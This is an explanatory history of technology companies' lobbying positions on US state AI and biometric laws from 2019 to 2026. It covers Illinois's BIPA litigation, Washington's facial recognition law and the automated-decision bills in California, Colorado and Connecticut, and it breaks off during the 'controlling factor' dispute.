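# How technology firms' positions on state AI legislation shifted from 2019 to 2026

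## How state AI bills are made and how companies take positions on them

State AI legislation in the United States regulates both the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and the development of the most powerful models. Congress passed no general AI statute between 2019 and 2026, and states such as Illinois, Colorado, California and New York wrote most of the country's binding rules. Throughout this period, technology companies and the associations that lobby for them responded to state bills in ways that ranged from campaigning against them to publicly endorsing them. Endorsements became more common from 2025.

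### From introduction to signature

A legislator introduces a bill in one of a state's two chambers. The prefix on the bill's number shows which one, so SB 53 is a Senate bill and HB 2643 is a House bill. Colorado puts the year before the number, as in SB 24-205. Legislative leaders send the bill to a committee that handles its subject, and the committee hears testimony and may pass the bill, rewrite it or let it die. In California, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a bill that costs money must also pass a fiscal committee. The full chamber then votes, the second chamber repeats the process, and the first chamber must agree to any changes the second makes. The governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it, and two thirds of both chambers can override a veto.

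Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, SB 24-205, went through this whole process in 37 days. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists its introduction on April 10, Senate passage on May 3, House passage on May 8 and the governor's signature on May 17. Legislators adopted nine amendments, at least one at each of the six stages where they could, and each was a chance for a company to gain or lose wording it wanted.

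Amendments can make a bill stricter or weaker. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, a staff analysis of a bill on frontier AI models, proposed committee amendments that would add outside audits. A year later the same committee passed a successor, SB 53, by 10 votes to 0, but the bill then changed so much on the Assembly floor that it had to return for a second hearing. The staff analysis for that hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed thirteen ways in which the text had become narrower in response to opponents, including the loss of an audit requirement. A company's position on SB 53 therefore means little without the date of the version it addressed.

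New York governors can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill to change it, an arrangement known in Albany as a chapter amendment. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, a guide from the government-reform group Reinvent Albany, describes a private handshake agreement among the governor, the Assembly and the Senate that has no legal force. The legislature usually passes the second bill between January and March. Until the governor signs it, the original text is the law, so for some weeks New York can have a statute on its books that the governor and legislature have already agreed to change.

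Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Governor Kathy Hochul had used chapter amendments on about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. One of those bills would have put the owners of limited liability companies in a public database. After a real estate lobbying group objected, Hochul's office negotiated a version that only law enforcement and regulators can see. Critics told Bragg and Mellins that such deals gut bills out of public view. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, a lead sponsor of the LLC bill, preferred a chapter amendment to a veto because legislators can return to the issue later. Legislators have little leverage to get more. As of early 2024, Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three annual sessions in a row without overriding a single veto. A company that loses the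 vote in June can therefore keep pressing the governor's office until December.

### The terms the bills turn on

Bills on automated decisions usually give separate duties to the *developer*, the firm that builds an AI system, and the *deployer*, the firm that uses it on people. BSA | The Software Alliance (2024), the trade association of business-software makers, told Colorado senators that, for example, a software company that builds a speech-recognition system is a developer, while a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans is a deployer, whether it built or bought the system. The division matters commercially because shifting a duty from developer to deployer shifts it from the seller to its customers. Most of these bills apply only to *consequential decisions*, meaning those about a person's job, credit, housing, health care, education or similar matters. They usually target *algorithmic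 discrimination*, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system.

A second group of bills regulates the model itself, whatever its use. A *frontier model* in these laws is a general-purpose model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, 10^26 in most of them. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. The figure is a total for the whole training run, although the committee's SB 53 analysis mistakenly gives it "per second" at one point. Legislators use computation as a stand-in for capability because, according to the same analysis, the leading models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computing resources to train. Some laws also consider the developer's size.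 California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 reserve their heaviest duties for a *large frontier developer*, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A bill can require a firm to publish information, or it can impose a *duty of care*, which obliges the firm to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm and makes it liable if it does not. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary of SB 24-205, describes a duty on developers to use "reasonable care" against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer that makes certain disclosures gets a rebuttable presumption of such care, meaning a court assumes the firm was careful unless the state proves otherwise. California's SB 53, by contrast, mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and lets them set the standard.

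Companies care as much about who can enforce a law as about what it requires. A *private right of action* lets individuals sue under a law that otherwise only the state could enforce. BSA's letter praised the Colorado bill for omitting this right and giving the attorney general exclusive authority, arguing that a single enforcer makes enforcement consistent. NetChoice (2026), an association of online businesses, made the same argument against an Illinois bill on AI companions, SB 316, saying that consistent compliance would be effectively impossible if every county prosecutor and private plaintiff could sue. Consumer and civil-rights groups see exclusive enforcement by the attorney general as a bottleneck. On the day of BSA's letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, asked the same Colorado committee to give the state's civil rights division enforcement powers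 as well.

*Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. SB 53 preempts city and county rules on frontier models, but in the AI debate the word nearly always refers to federal law overriding state law. Under "floor" preemption, the federal rule is a minimum and stronger state laws survive; other versions override all state rules on the subject. Firms that want federal preemption usually complain of a *patchwork*, their word for differing rules in many states. In testimony on Connecticut's SB 5, NetChoice (2026) said a company with customers nationwide would face a computation threshold in Connecticut, an algorithmic-discrimination regime in Colorado, a list of prohibited purposes in Texas, and transparency and watermarking mandates in California. Congress had considered preemption repeatedly but had not enacted it by early December 2026.

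### The companies and their associations

Enterprise software firms sell to other businesses. Workday makes human-resources software, Salesforce makes customer-management software, and Microsoft and IBM sell a wide range of business systems. These firms are typically developers whose customers are deployers, so bills on hiring and lending tools concern them most. The same bills concern the large consumer platforms, Google, Meta and Amazon, for some of their products, but these companies also train large models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are frontier labs, companies whose main business is building the most capable models, and the computation thresholds in frontier bills are aimed at them. The categories overlap (Google DeepMind is a frontier lab inside a platform company, and Microsoft has long been a major investor in OpenAI), but they predict fairly well which bills a firm will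 care about.

Investors are a separate interest group. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, speak for startups that fear rules designed for their largest rivals. LAist counted startup founders and investors, along with the big technology companies, among the fiercest critics of SB 1047.

Much of the lobbying goes through trade associations, whose memberships overlap:

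| Association | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| BSA | Business-software makers, including IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP and Workday |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Internet and technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta |
| TechNet | Technology companies across the sector, Google among them |
| NetChoice | E-commerce and online businesses |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies; its corporate partners have included Google and Amazon |
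| Tech:NYC | Technology companies in New York, including Google and Meta |

BSA's membership explains a good deal about its positions. In one letter, it welcomed Colorado's rules on high-risk systems but asked senators to strike the bill's entire section on general-purpose models, saying the section regulated a technology when regulating particular uses would be enough.

### How a company's position becomes public

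Records of positions on bills differ from state to state. In Illinois, anyone may file a witness slip, an online form for a committee hearing. According to a guide from the ACLU of Illinois (2026), filers can register as a proponent, as an opponent, or as having no position on the merits, either for themselves or, with permission, for an organization. Slips are attached to a bill number, but Illinois legislators sometimes move a text from one bill into another. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2643* (2025) proposes that slips follow the text, which implies that they currently do not. A tally of a bill's slips can therefore include views on language that has since moved to another bill.

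California's committee analyses list the groups that support a bill, oppose it, or "oppose unless amended", which means they will drop their objection if the bill's author accepts their changes. In the September 2025 analysis of SB 53, Anthropic was the only large frontier lab listed, and it supported the bill. BSA, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, while TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI did not appear. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments were printed the week before.

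Colorado collects the most detail, because its lobbyists must declare a position client by client. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyist FAQs*, they have 72 hours to report a new position or a change of position during the session. The filings on SB 24-205 show how much a label can leave open:

| Client | Position on SB 24-205, with start date in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google | Amending, April 19 |
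| Microsoft | Amending, April 19 |
| Salesforce | Amending, May 1 |
| TechNet | Amending, April 16 |
| Amazon | Monitoring, March 1 and April 15; amending, April 12 |
| Meta | Amending, April 19; monitoring, May 6 |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposing, April 23 |
| Consumer Reports | Supporting, May 1 |
| CCIA | Opposing, May 24 |

"Amending" covers both a firm that likes a bill but wants a definition fixed and one that hopes to remove most of the bill's substance. Under the rules of the Colorado Secretary of State (2019), "monitoring" means that the lobbyist is not currently communicating support or opposition, or trying to influence the drafting. Yet through May and June, Amazon and Meta each had one lobbyist registered as amending and others as monitoring, so the label describes the lobbyist's work better than the client's opinion. The dates also need careful reading, because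 one Amazon filing begins forty days before the bill was introduced, and CCIA registered its opposition a week after the governor had signed.

Letters are better evidence, because they give reasons and often propose exact wording. Hearings add less because speaking time is limited. At the second SB 53 hearing, the chair allowed two witnesses a side, two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Companies also speak through the press. Microsoft, for example, told KQED that it had taken no position on SB 1047. An executive's remark is even weaker evidence. Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in a post on X, but whether that counts as xAI's position is a matter of judgment.

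A firm's silence is the hardest position to interpret, because the firm can keep quiet while its association fights a bill. Associations also disclaim the connection, as NetChoice (2024) did when it told a Wisconsin committee that its views "do not necessarily represent the views of every NetChoice member company." The disclaimer is fair, since members do disagree, but it also lets a member benefit from opposition it never has to defend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, runs into this problem in its company-by-company tracker. For Google's position on SB 53, it gives TechNet's opposition, and it says that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act "through" Tech:NYC, CCIA and another group, the AI Alliance. It records no public stance for OpenAI on SB 53, although the next entry quotes an OpenAI letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to align California with federal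 and global rules instead of adding its own. A reader could reasonably call that letter opposition. It is safer to credit a position to whoever signed it, and to treat an association's stance only as a clue to what its members want.

Lobbying reports show companies' lobbying activity but not their positions. In California, employers of lobbyists list the bills they actively lobbied each quarter, but not whether they supported or opposed them. The California Fair Political Practices Commission tells them to leave out bills they only monitored. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act while that bill awaited Governor Hochul's decision. The spending figures don't show which clauses the two companies wanted changed.

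Companies can influence a bill before it is introduced. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the Colorado committee that SB 24-205 drew on a Connecticut bill, and that key parts of the Connecticut bill tracked Workday's model legislation "almost verbatim". Registers of supporters and opponents would not record that kind of influence, or a request made to a governor's staff during private negotiations over a chapter amendment.

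## Biometric privacy, hiring videos and facial recognition, 2019 to 2022

Illinois regulated some of the data that AI systems use a decade before state legislators began writing bills about AI itself. Its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. At the time, companies were testing finger-scan payments at Chicago grocery stores and gas stations, and legislators reasoned that a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. Facebook and Google later built face recognition into their photo services, and BIPA became the first state law to cost a technology platform hundreds of millions of dollars over an AI feature.

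### What BIPA requires and who can enforce it

Under BIPA, before a private company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data, and it may disclose the data only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. The law exempts contractors working for state or local government and financial institutions covered by federal financial-privacy law.

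Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. For each violation, a plaintiff can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or actual damages if those are higher, plus attorneys' fees. The fixed sums are *liquidated damages*, which a plaintiff can recover without proving the size of a loss. The 2008 text left unclear whether a person with no loss counts as aggrieved, and whether "each violation" means each person or each scan. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled against business on the first question in 2019 and on the second in 2023.

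The first case began in 2014, when the amusement park Six Flags Great America scanned the thumb of 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach, who was there on a school trip, to set up his season pass. According to the complaint, the park did not tell him or his mother in writing why it was collecting the print or how long it would keep it, and neither signed a release. The suit alleged no theft, leak or financial loss, and a lower court held that such a "technical violation" was not enough to sue. On January 25, 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Illinois courts had long treated a person as aggrieved when someone violates their legal rights, and the justices pointed out that legislators had expressly required actual damage in other statutes. They also noted that private lawsuits are the only way to enforce BIPA, so making people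 wait for irreversible harm before suing would defeat the law's purpose.

The ruling made BIPA expensive for companies by making class actions much easier. If nobody has to prove a loss, one lawsuit can cover everyone whose data a company collected without the required paperwork. The Internet Association (2018), a lobby whose members included Facebook, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce, had warned the court of this in a brief supporting Six Flags. It wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers deliberately avoided alleging harm, because individual injuries would make a class harder to certify, and that the result would be "no-injury class actions calculated to extract massive settlements and chill innovation." The association accepted that biometric data carries risks and that companies' use of it needs reasonable limits, but it wanted only people who had suffered real-world harm, such as a data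 breach or serious emotional distress, to be able to sue.

### Facebook's $650 million settlement

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature identified faces in uploaded photos and suggested whom to tag. In 2015, Illinois users sued, alleging that Facebook had created and stored templates of their faces without the notice and consent BIPA requires. Facebook argued that California law applied under its user agreement and that the users had suffered no injury. It lost on both points, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. The parties then agreed to settle for $550 million, but the trial judge, James Donato, refused to approve the deal, partly because it did not seem to require Facebook to make meaningful changes.

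The revised settlement added $100 million. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default for users who had not opted in, and to delete the templates of class members who did not give express consent. A Facebook product manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide. Donato approved the settlement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on February 26, 2021 (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, 2021). Each claimant was to receive at least $345.

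Facebook's potential liability was far larger than its $650 million settlement. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook to pay $650 million settlement over US privacy dispute* (2021), an AFP report, put the number of users sharing the payment at 1.6 million. The court gave the claims rate as about 22%, which implies a class of roughly seven million. Damages of $1,000 per person for negligence would have cost Facebook about $7 billion, and damages of $5,000 per person for recklessness would have cost about $36 billion. Donato thought the discount fair because the users could have lost at trial. A jury might have accepted, for example, that the software used photographs, which BIPA excludes, or that Facebook had obtained consent.

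A Facebook spokesperson told AFP that the company was pleased to "move past this matter." But less than three weeks before the approval, Facebook, Google and eBay had filed a brief in an unrelated U.S. Supreme Court case, citing the settlement and asking the justices to reject the idea that a statutory privacy violation is in itself an injury. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that plaintiffs in federal court must show concrete harm. That limited the suits federal courts could hear, but BIPA also lets people sue in Illinois state courts, where *Rosenbach* still applied. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates, citing public concern and unsettled regulation.

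### Attempts to amend BIPA, and the 2024 limit on damages

Legislators sympathetic to business tried to change BIPA soon after *Rosenbach*. A 2019 Illinois Senate bill, SB 2134, would have removed the private right of action and left enforcement to state authorities. In the same two-year session, House Republican leader Jim Durkin introduced *HB5374*, which would have kept lawsuits but required people to sue within one year and give the company 30 days' written notice first. It would also have let companies show their retention policies only to the people whose data they collected, instead of publishing them. The bill's synopsis doesn't list who requested it, so it can't be attributed to any particular firm. Legislators reintroduced the same proposal in the 2023–2024 session as *HB2252*, and again on February 1, 2024, as *HB4686*. None of these bills became law.

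By then the dispute had spread well beyond technology companies. Any employer with a fingerprint time clock could face a suit, so the business coalition against BIPA grew. When the hamburger chain White Castle asked the Illinois Supreme Court to hold that a claim arises only at the first unlawful scan, the Retail Litigation Center and three other retail and restaurant groups sought to file a brief supporting the company.

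On February 17, 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against White Castle by four votes to three, holding that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). Earlier that month, in another case, it had given plaintiffs five years to sue. *BIPA Claims Accrue with Each Scan* (2023), a note by the law firm Locke Lord, read the two rulings together with *Rosenbach* and concluded that plaintiffs could claim $1,000 or $5,000 for each unauthorized scan over five years without proving injury. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. The majority thought judges probably had discretion to award less and, as quoted in Justia's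 *Illinois Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, "respectfully suggested" that the legislature address the problem.

Business groups asked the court to reconsider. The *Brief of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Commerce* cited a count by the U.S. Chamber's own legal-reform institute of more than 900 BIPA suits between 2015 and early 2021. It named Kroger, Panera and a restaurant called Wings Over Englewood among the defendants. The chambers argued that defendants facing ruinous damages would settle even baseless claims, so courts would seldom get to set a sensible amount. If the court would not change its reading, they wanted it to tell judges to award no more than needed to compensate people and deter violations. The court denied a rehearing in July 2023.

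The legislature then did much of what the chambers had asked. Illinois *Public Act 103-0769*, which the governor signed in August 2024, treats a company's repeated collection of the same biometric data from the same person by the same method as one violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same rule applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The act also allows companies to obtain consent by electronic signature. It did not change the notice duties, the dollar amounts or the right to sue without proof of injury.

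To illustrate the change, suppose a warehouse worker clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for five years, for a total of 2,500 scans. The employer never obtained a written release, and the time clock sends each scan to an outside payroll company without consent.

| Maximum liquidated damages for one worker | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Collection only, negligent | $2.5 million | $1,000 |
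| Collection only, reckless or intentional | $12.5 million | $5,000 |
| Collection and disclosure to one company, negligent | $5 million | $2,000 |
| Collection and disclosure to one company, reckless or intentional | $25 million | $10,000 |

The figures for the old law are maximums, since judges could have awarded less. White Castle's estimate works out to about $1.8 million per worker, in the same range. After the amendment, an employer with 100 such workers would face at most $200,000 for negligence, enough to make compliance worthwhile without threatening most firms' survival. The amendment matters much less for a platform with millions of users. Facebook's exposure of about $7 billion assumed only one recovery per person, so the amendment would not have reduced it.

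Companies then fought over whether the limit covered lawsuits already under way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in September 2025 arguing that it did (*Case Updates*, 2026). On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court agreed in a case against the railroad Union Pacific. The judges treated the amendment as a change to remedies, which Illinois law applies to pending cases (Canter, *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Illinois state courts can still disagree, although lawyers expected settlements to shrink (Law360, *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*, 2026). The right to sue remained in force. In October 2026, Bilyk reported that a class action by truck drivers against Union Pacific could go ahead (*State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*, 2026). The campaign against BIPA also continued after the amendment,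 with the U.S. Chamber's Institute for Legal Reform (2026) still calling the law "a national posterchild for litigation abuse" in April 2026.

### The Illinois law on hiring videos

In August 2019, seven months after *Rosenbach*, Illinois adopted a much gentler law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020. It applies to employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyze them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may assess them, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it considers, and get their consent. The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone else holding a copy to do the same.

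The act does not define artificial intelligence, set a penalty, name an enforcer or create a right to sue. It does not clearly bar employers from rejecting everyone who refuses consent. An amendment in force from 2022 requires employers that rely solely on AI to choose who gets an in-person interview to send the state data on applicants' race and ethnicity. State officials analyze the data for signs of bias.

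The act's duties fall on employers, so the firms selling the software had little reason to fight it. HireVue, the best known of them, made software that scored recorded interviews partly on facial movements. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, saying that the visual data added little to its predictions and that public concern outweighed the benefit. This is weak evidence that the Illinois act influenced HireVue, since the company was under pressure from several directions. The comparison with BIPA is more informative, because BIPA gave people a right to sue and the video interview law did not. In 2022, job applicants used that right to sue HireVue itself, alleging that its interview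 software had collected their face geometry without the required consent.

### Washington's facial recognition law and the June 2020 announcements

Microsoft, by contrast, asked for regulation. Its president, Brad Smith, publicly called on governments to regulate facial recognition in July 2018 and proposed specific rules that December. Washington, Microsoft's home state, adopted several of those ideas in SB 6280, which Governor Jay Inslee signed on March 31, 2020. The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked at Microsoft. In a company blog post on the day of the signing, Smith welcomed the law as a significant breakthrough.

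The law applies to state and local agencies, including the police, and took effect in July 2021. Before using facial recognition, an agency must give public notice and publish an accountability report. It must test the system in operational conditions, train its staff, and have a person review any decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as one about housing, employment or health care. Later AI bills cover a similar list of "consequential decisions". Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies and some searches for missing people. Vendors must offer an interface that lets outsiders test their software for accuracy and for differences between demographic groups. Microsoft already sold face recognition through such an interface, so this rule required little extra work from it and could have been harder for competitors that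 didn't already offer such access.

The ACLU of Washington opposed the bill and wanted a moratorium. It argued that procedural rules would legitimize a technology that communities had not agreed to, and would help it spread. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since Microsoft focused on how agencies should use facial recognition and the ACLU on whether they should use it at all.

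Two months later, the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer made that second question hard for companies to avoid. Three of them changed their policies within four days:

| Company | Date in 2020 | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8 | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software |
| Amazon | June 10 | Barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year |
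| Microsoft | June 11 | Would not sell facial recognition to US police until a national law, grounded in human rights, was in place |

The commitments differed in strength. IBM left the market and wrote to Congress opposing the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon announced a temporary pause, which it extended indefinitely in May 2021, but still allowed anti-trafficking organizations to use the software. Microsoft's promise covered only police sales, and Smith said the company had not been selling the technology to US police departments. All three companies called for federal action, which Congress did not take. The companies were willing to give up a product line under public pressure, but none of their announcements committed them to a duty that outsiders could enforce.

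### Did firms learn to accept notice and resist lawsuits?

There is good evidence that technology firms resisted private lawsuits in this period, and less that their experience in Illinois led them to accept notice duties. Their opposition to private lawsuits did not come from *Rosenbach*, because the Internet Association had already taken that position in September 2018, four months before the ruling. *Rosenbach* and the Facebook settlement changed how much such lawsuits could cost firms, and by 2021 firms could state that cost in dollars.

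Facebook argued in court for years that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) did not apply to it, then accepted notice and an opt-in default as terms of a settlement. Repeated bills in the Illinois House would have loosened BIPA's disclosure rules as well as limiting lawsuits. Microsoft went furthest toward accepting regulation. In Washington State it supported rules that went well beyond notice, but most of those duties fell on government agencies.

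In 2020, Washington's legislature also considered a general privacy bill, the Washington Privacy Act, which would have put duties directly on companies. Microsoft had publicly supported the proposal since 2019. The Senate's version left enforcement to the attorney general, while the House wanted individuals to be able to sue. The two chambers agreed on much of the rest but could not resolve this dispute, and the bill died in March 2020. A year later, Virginia passed a similar privacy law that only the attorney general could enforce, and Amazon and Microsoft both supported it.

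## Enterprise software firms and bills on automated decisions, 2021 to 2024

The Illinois and Washington laws each dealt with a particular technology. From 2021, legislators in several states tried to regulate automated decisions made with any software. Most of their bills shared one structure, which some makers of business software, especially Workday, promoted. The broader technology associations usually fought the bills. Colorado enacted a law with a version of that structure in May 2024.

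### How the model works

These bills apply when an AI system makes a consequential decision or plays a large enough part in one. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the employer is the deployer and the seller is the developer. One or both must complete an *impact assessment*, usually every year. This is a written review of the system's purpose, data, risk of discrimination and safeguards against that risk. The developer must give the employer documentation on the system's training data, limits and intended uses. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system, and some bills also require it to explain a rejection or offer another way to be considered. Both firms have a legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

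The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies privacy policy, found that regulating automated decisions was the most common approach to AI among state legislators. This approach also suited business-software firms. In a letter on a California bill, their trade group BSA (2023) pointed out that it had already published a framework for reducing AI bias, built around impact assessments. The bills would have required much of what BSA already recommended to its members.

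### California's bills, 2021 to 2024

Assemblymember Ed Chau introduced California's first bills on automated decisions. His 2020 bill on businesses that supplied automated decision systems died in committee, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). His next bill, AB 13 of 2021, covered only systems that state agencies wanted to buy for high-risk uses. It would have required vendors to submit an impact assessment and agencies to report how they planned to use the system. Legislators eventually replaced the bill's text with an unrelated measure.

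In 2023, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331, which covered private companies as well as government. Developers and deployers would have had to send their impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days, or face a $10,000 fine for each day they used a tool without submitting one. Individuals could have sued from 2026. The April 2023 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents. No large software firm appears under its own name. In a coalition letter, CalChamber's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), the opponents agreed that reducing bias was critical but argued that bias exists whether or not a person makes the decision.

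BSA was more favorable in May. It supported the split between developers and deployers, the impact assessments and a requirement that firms run an internal program to manage discrimination risks, but it also asked for substantial changes. It wanted the bill to cover decisions about "eligibility for" jobs, housing and similar goods, because the existing phrase, "relating to the impact of", could cover software that schedules medical appointments. Committee staff had said that a system assigning shifts to fast-food workers would probably be covered. BSA used the same example to argue that such a tool should not face the same rules as one used for hiring.

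BSA also wanted a single state enforcer and no private lawsuits. By then, amendments had limited the private right of action to suits against deployers whose tools discriminated, so applicants could not have used it to sue the software's makers. BSA still objected, warning that companies sued under the bill would pass the cost along through "secondary business-on-business litigation", in which they would sue their software vendors.

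AB 331 stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Capitol Weekly thought Bauer-Kahan would very likely reconsider the private right of action, and the successor bill, AB 2930, appeared in February 2024 without one. It also required firms to submit their assessments only if the Civil Rights Department asked for them. Microsoft and Workday supported it, and BSA's position was "support if amended". Microsoft told the committee that not all organizations would adopt responsible practices voluntarily. Workday called a "wait and see" approach to AI unworkable. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

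Two rounds of amendments then changed who supported the bill. In April, Bauer-Kahan amended it to widen the definition of a covered tool, bar developers from supplying discriminatory tools and let the Civil Rights Department sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) describes several concessions to business in the June version. That version exempted impact assessments from public-records requests and, as Google had asked, narrowed the definition of discrimination from "unjustified" to "unlawful" treatment. Google had argued that the old wording would create different standards of illegal discrimination for software and for people.

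The June version was harder on vendors in other respects. It moved work from customers to sellers by exempting deployers from assessing a tool they used as intended, without substantial changes, if the developer had already assessed it. A developer whose assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination could not supply the tool until it had reduced that risk.

By the July hearing, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Reports had moved from "support if amended" to support. Google and the Consumer Technology Association were listed as opponents, while Microsoft, Workday and BSA were not listed on either side. Workday had moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" after the April hearing because of earlier changes to the text, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Chandler Morse, its vice president of public policy, said, "This is not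 an outcome we welcome." The bill had passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 14, but it did not become law, and Bauer-Kahan announced a third attempt the following year.

### Workday's model bill and Connecticut's SB 2

Workday had a direct stake in these bills. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing the company in federal court, alleging that its software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday said the suit was without merit.

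Workday was also promoting its own legislation. The Record reported in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* (2024) that the company had circulated a draft bill marked confidential. The Record obtained the draft and found closely matching language in bills introduced in January and February 2024 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. In October 2023, Morse had told Maryland legislators that Workday was in active discussions in at least five state capitals.

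Workday could promote its ideas to legislators without lobbying in every state. It said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. On March 1, 2024, a Workday executive presented the company's ideas to a working group of legislators from many states, run by Connecticut senator James Maroney. Maroney confirmed that Workday had sent him its draft and that he had considered it. In Washington State, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies and had also talked to a California legislator with a similar bill.

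Matching language does not show who wrote it first. California's earlier bill, AB 331, already contained the most disputed phrase, "controlling factor", in the spring of 2023, so Workday could have contributed the phrase to that bill or borrowed it from there. Workday's role in AB 2930 is clearer, since Morse said in Bauer-Kahan's press release that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

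Microsoft representatives also testified on AI regulation at a Washington State hearing in December 2023, alongside others from Workday and Salesforce. Salesforce's aims are harder to establish because its registration as "amending" in Colorado does not show which changes it wanted.

Connecticut's SB 2, sponsored by Maroney, came close to passing. The bill's text, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024), defined discrimination in terms of "automated decision tools", and a substitute version referred more broadly to AI systems. From July 2025, developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Connecticut Senate Democrats (2024) announced that IBM and Microsoft had endorsed the bill, and Maroney told CT Mirror that Google had shifted from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association opposed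 the bill, warning in a letter quoted by Fortune (2024) of compliance duties that "would reach far beyond Connecticut".

The state Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, then threatened a veto, even though two of the country's largest technology companies had endorsed the bill. Newsday (2024) reported that Lamont feared it would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier. House leaders never called a vote, and the bill died at the May 8 deadline, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024).

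### "Controlling factor" or "substantial factor"

The most important dispute was over how much influence a system must have before a law applies. Workday's draft and the bills that resembled it covered tools "specifically developed and marketed to" make a consequential decision or be the *controlling factor* in one. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Record that the phrase "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". A company could say that a person always makes the final decision, which would be hard to disprove without an independent audit. It might then not have to tell applicants it was using AI. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions, stays in control and is accountable for the outcome.

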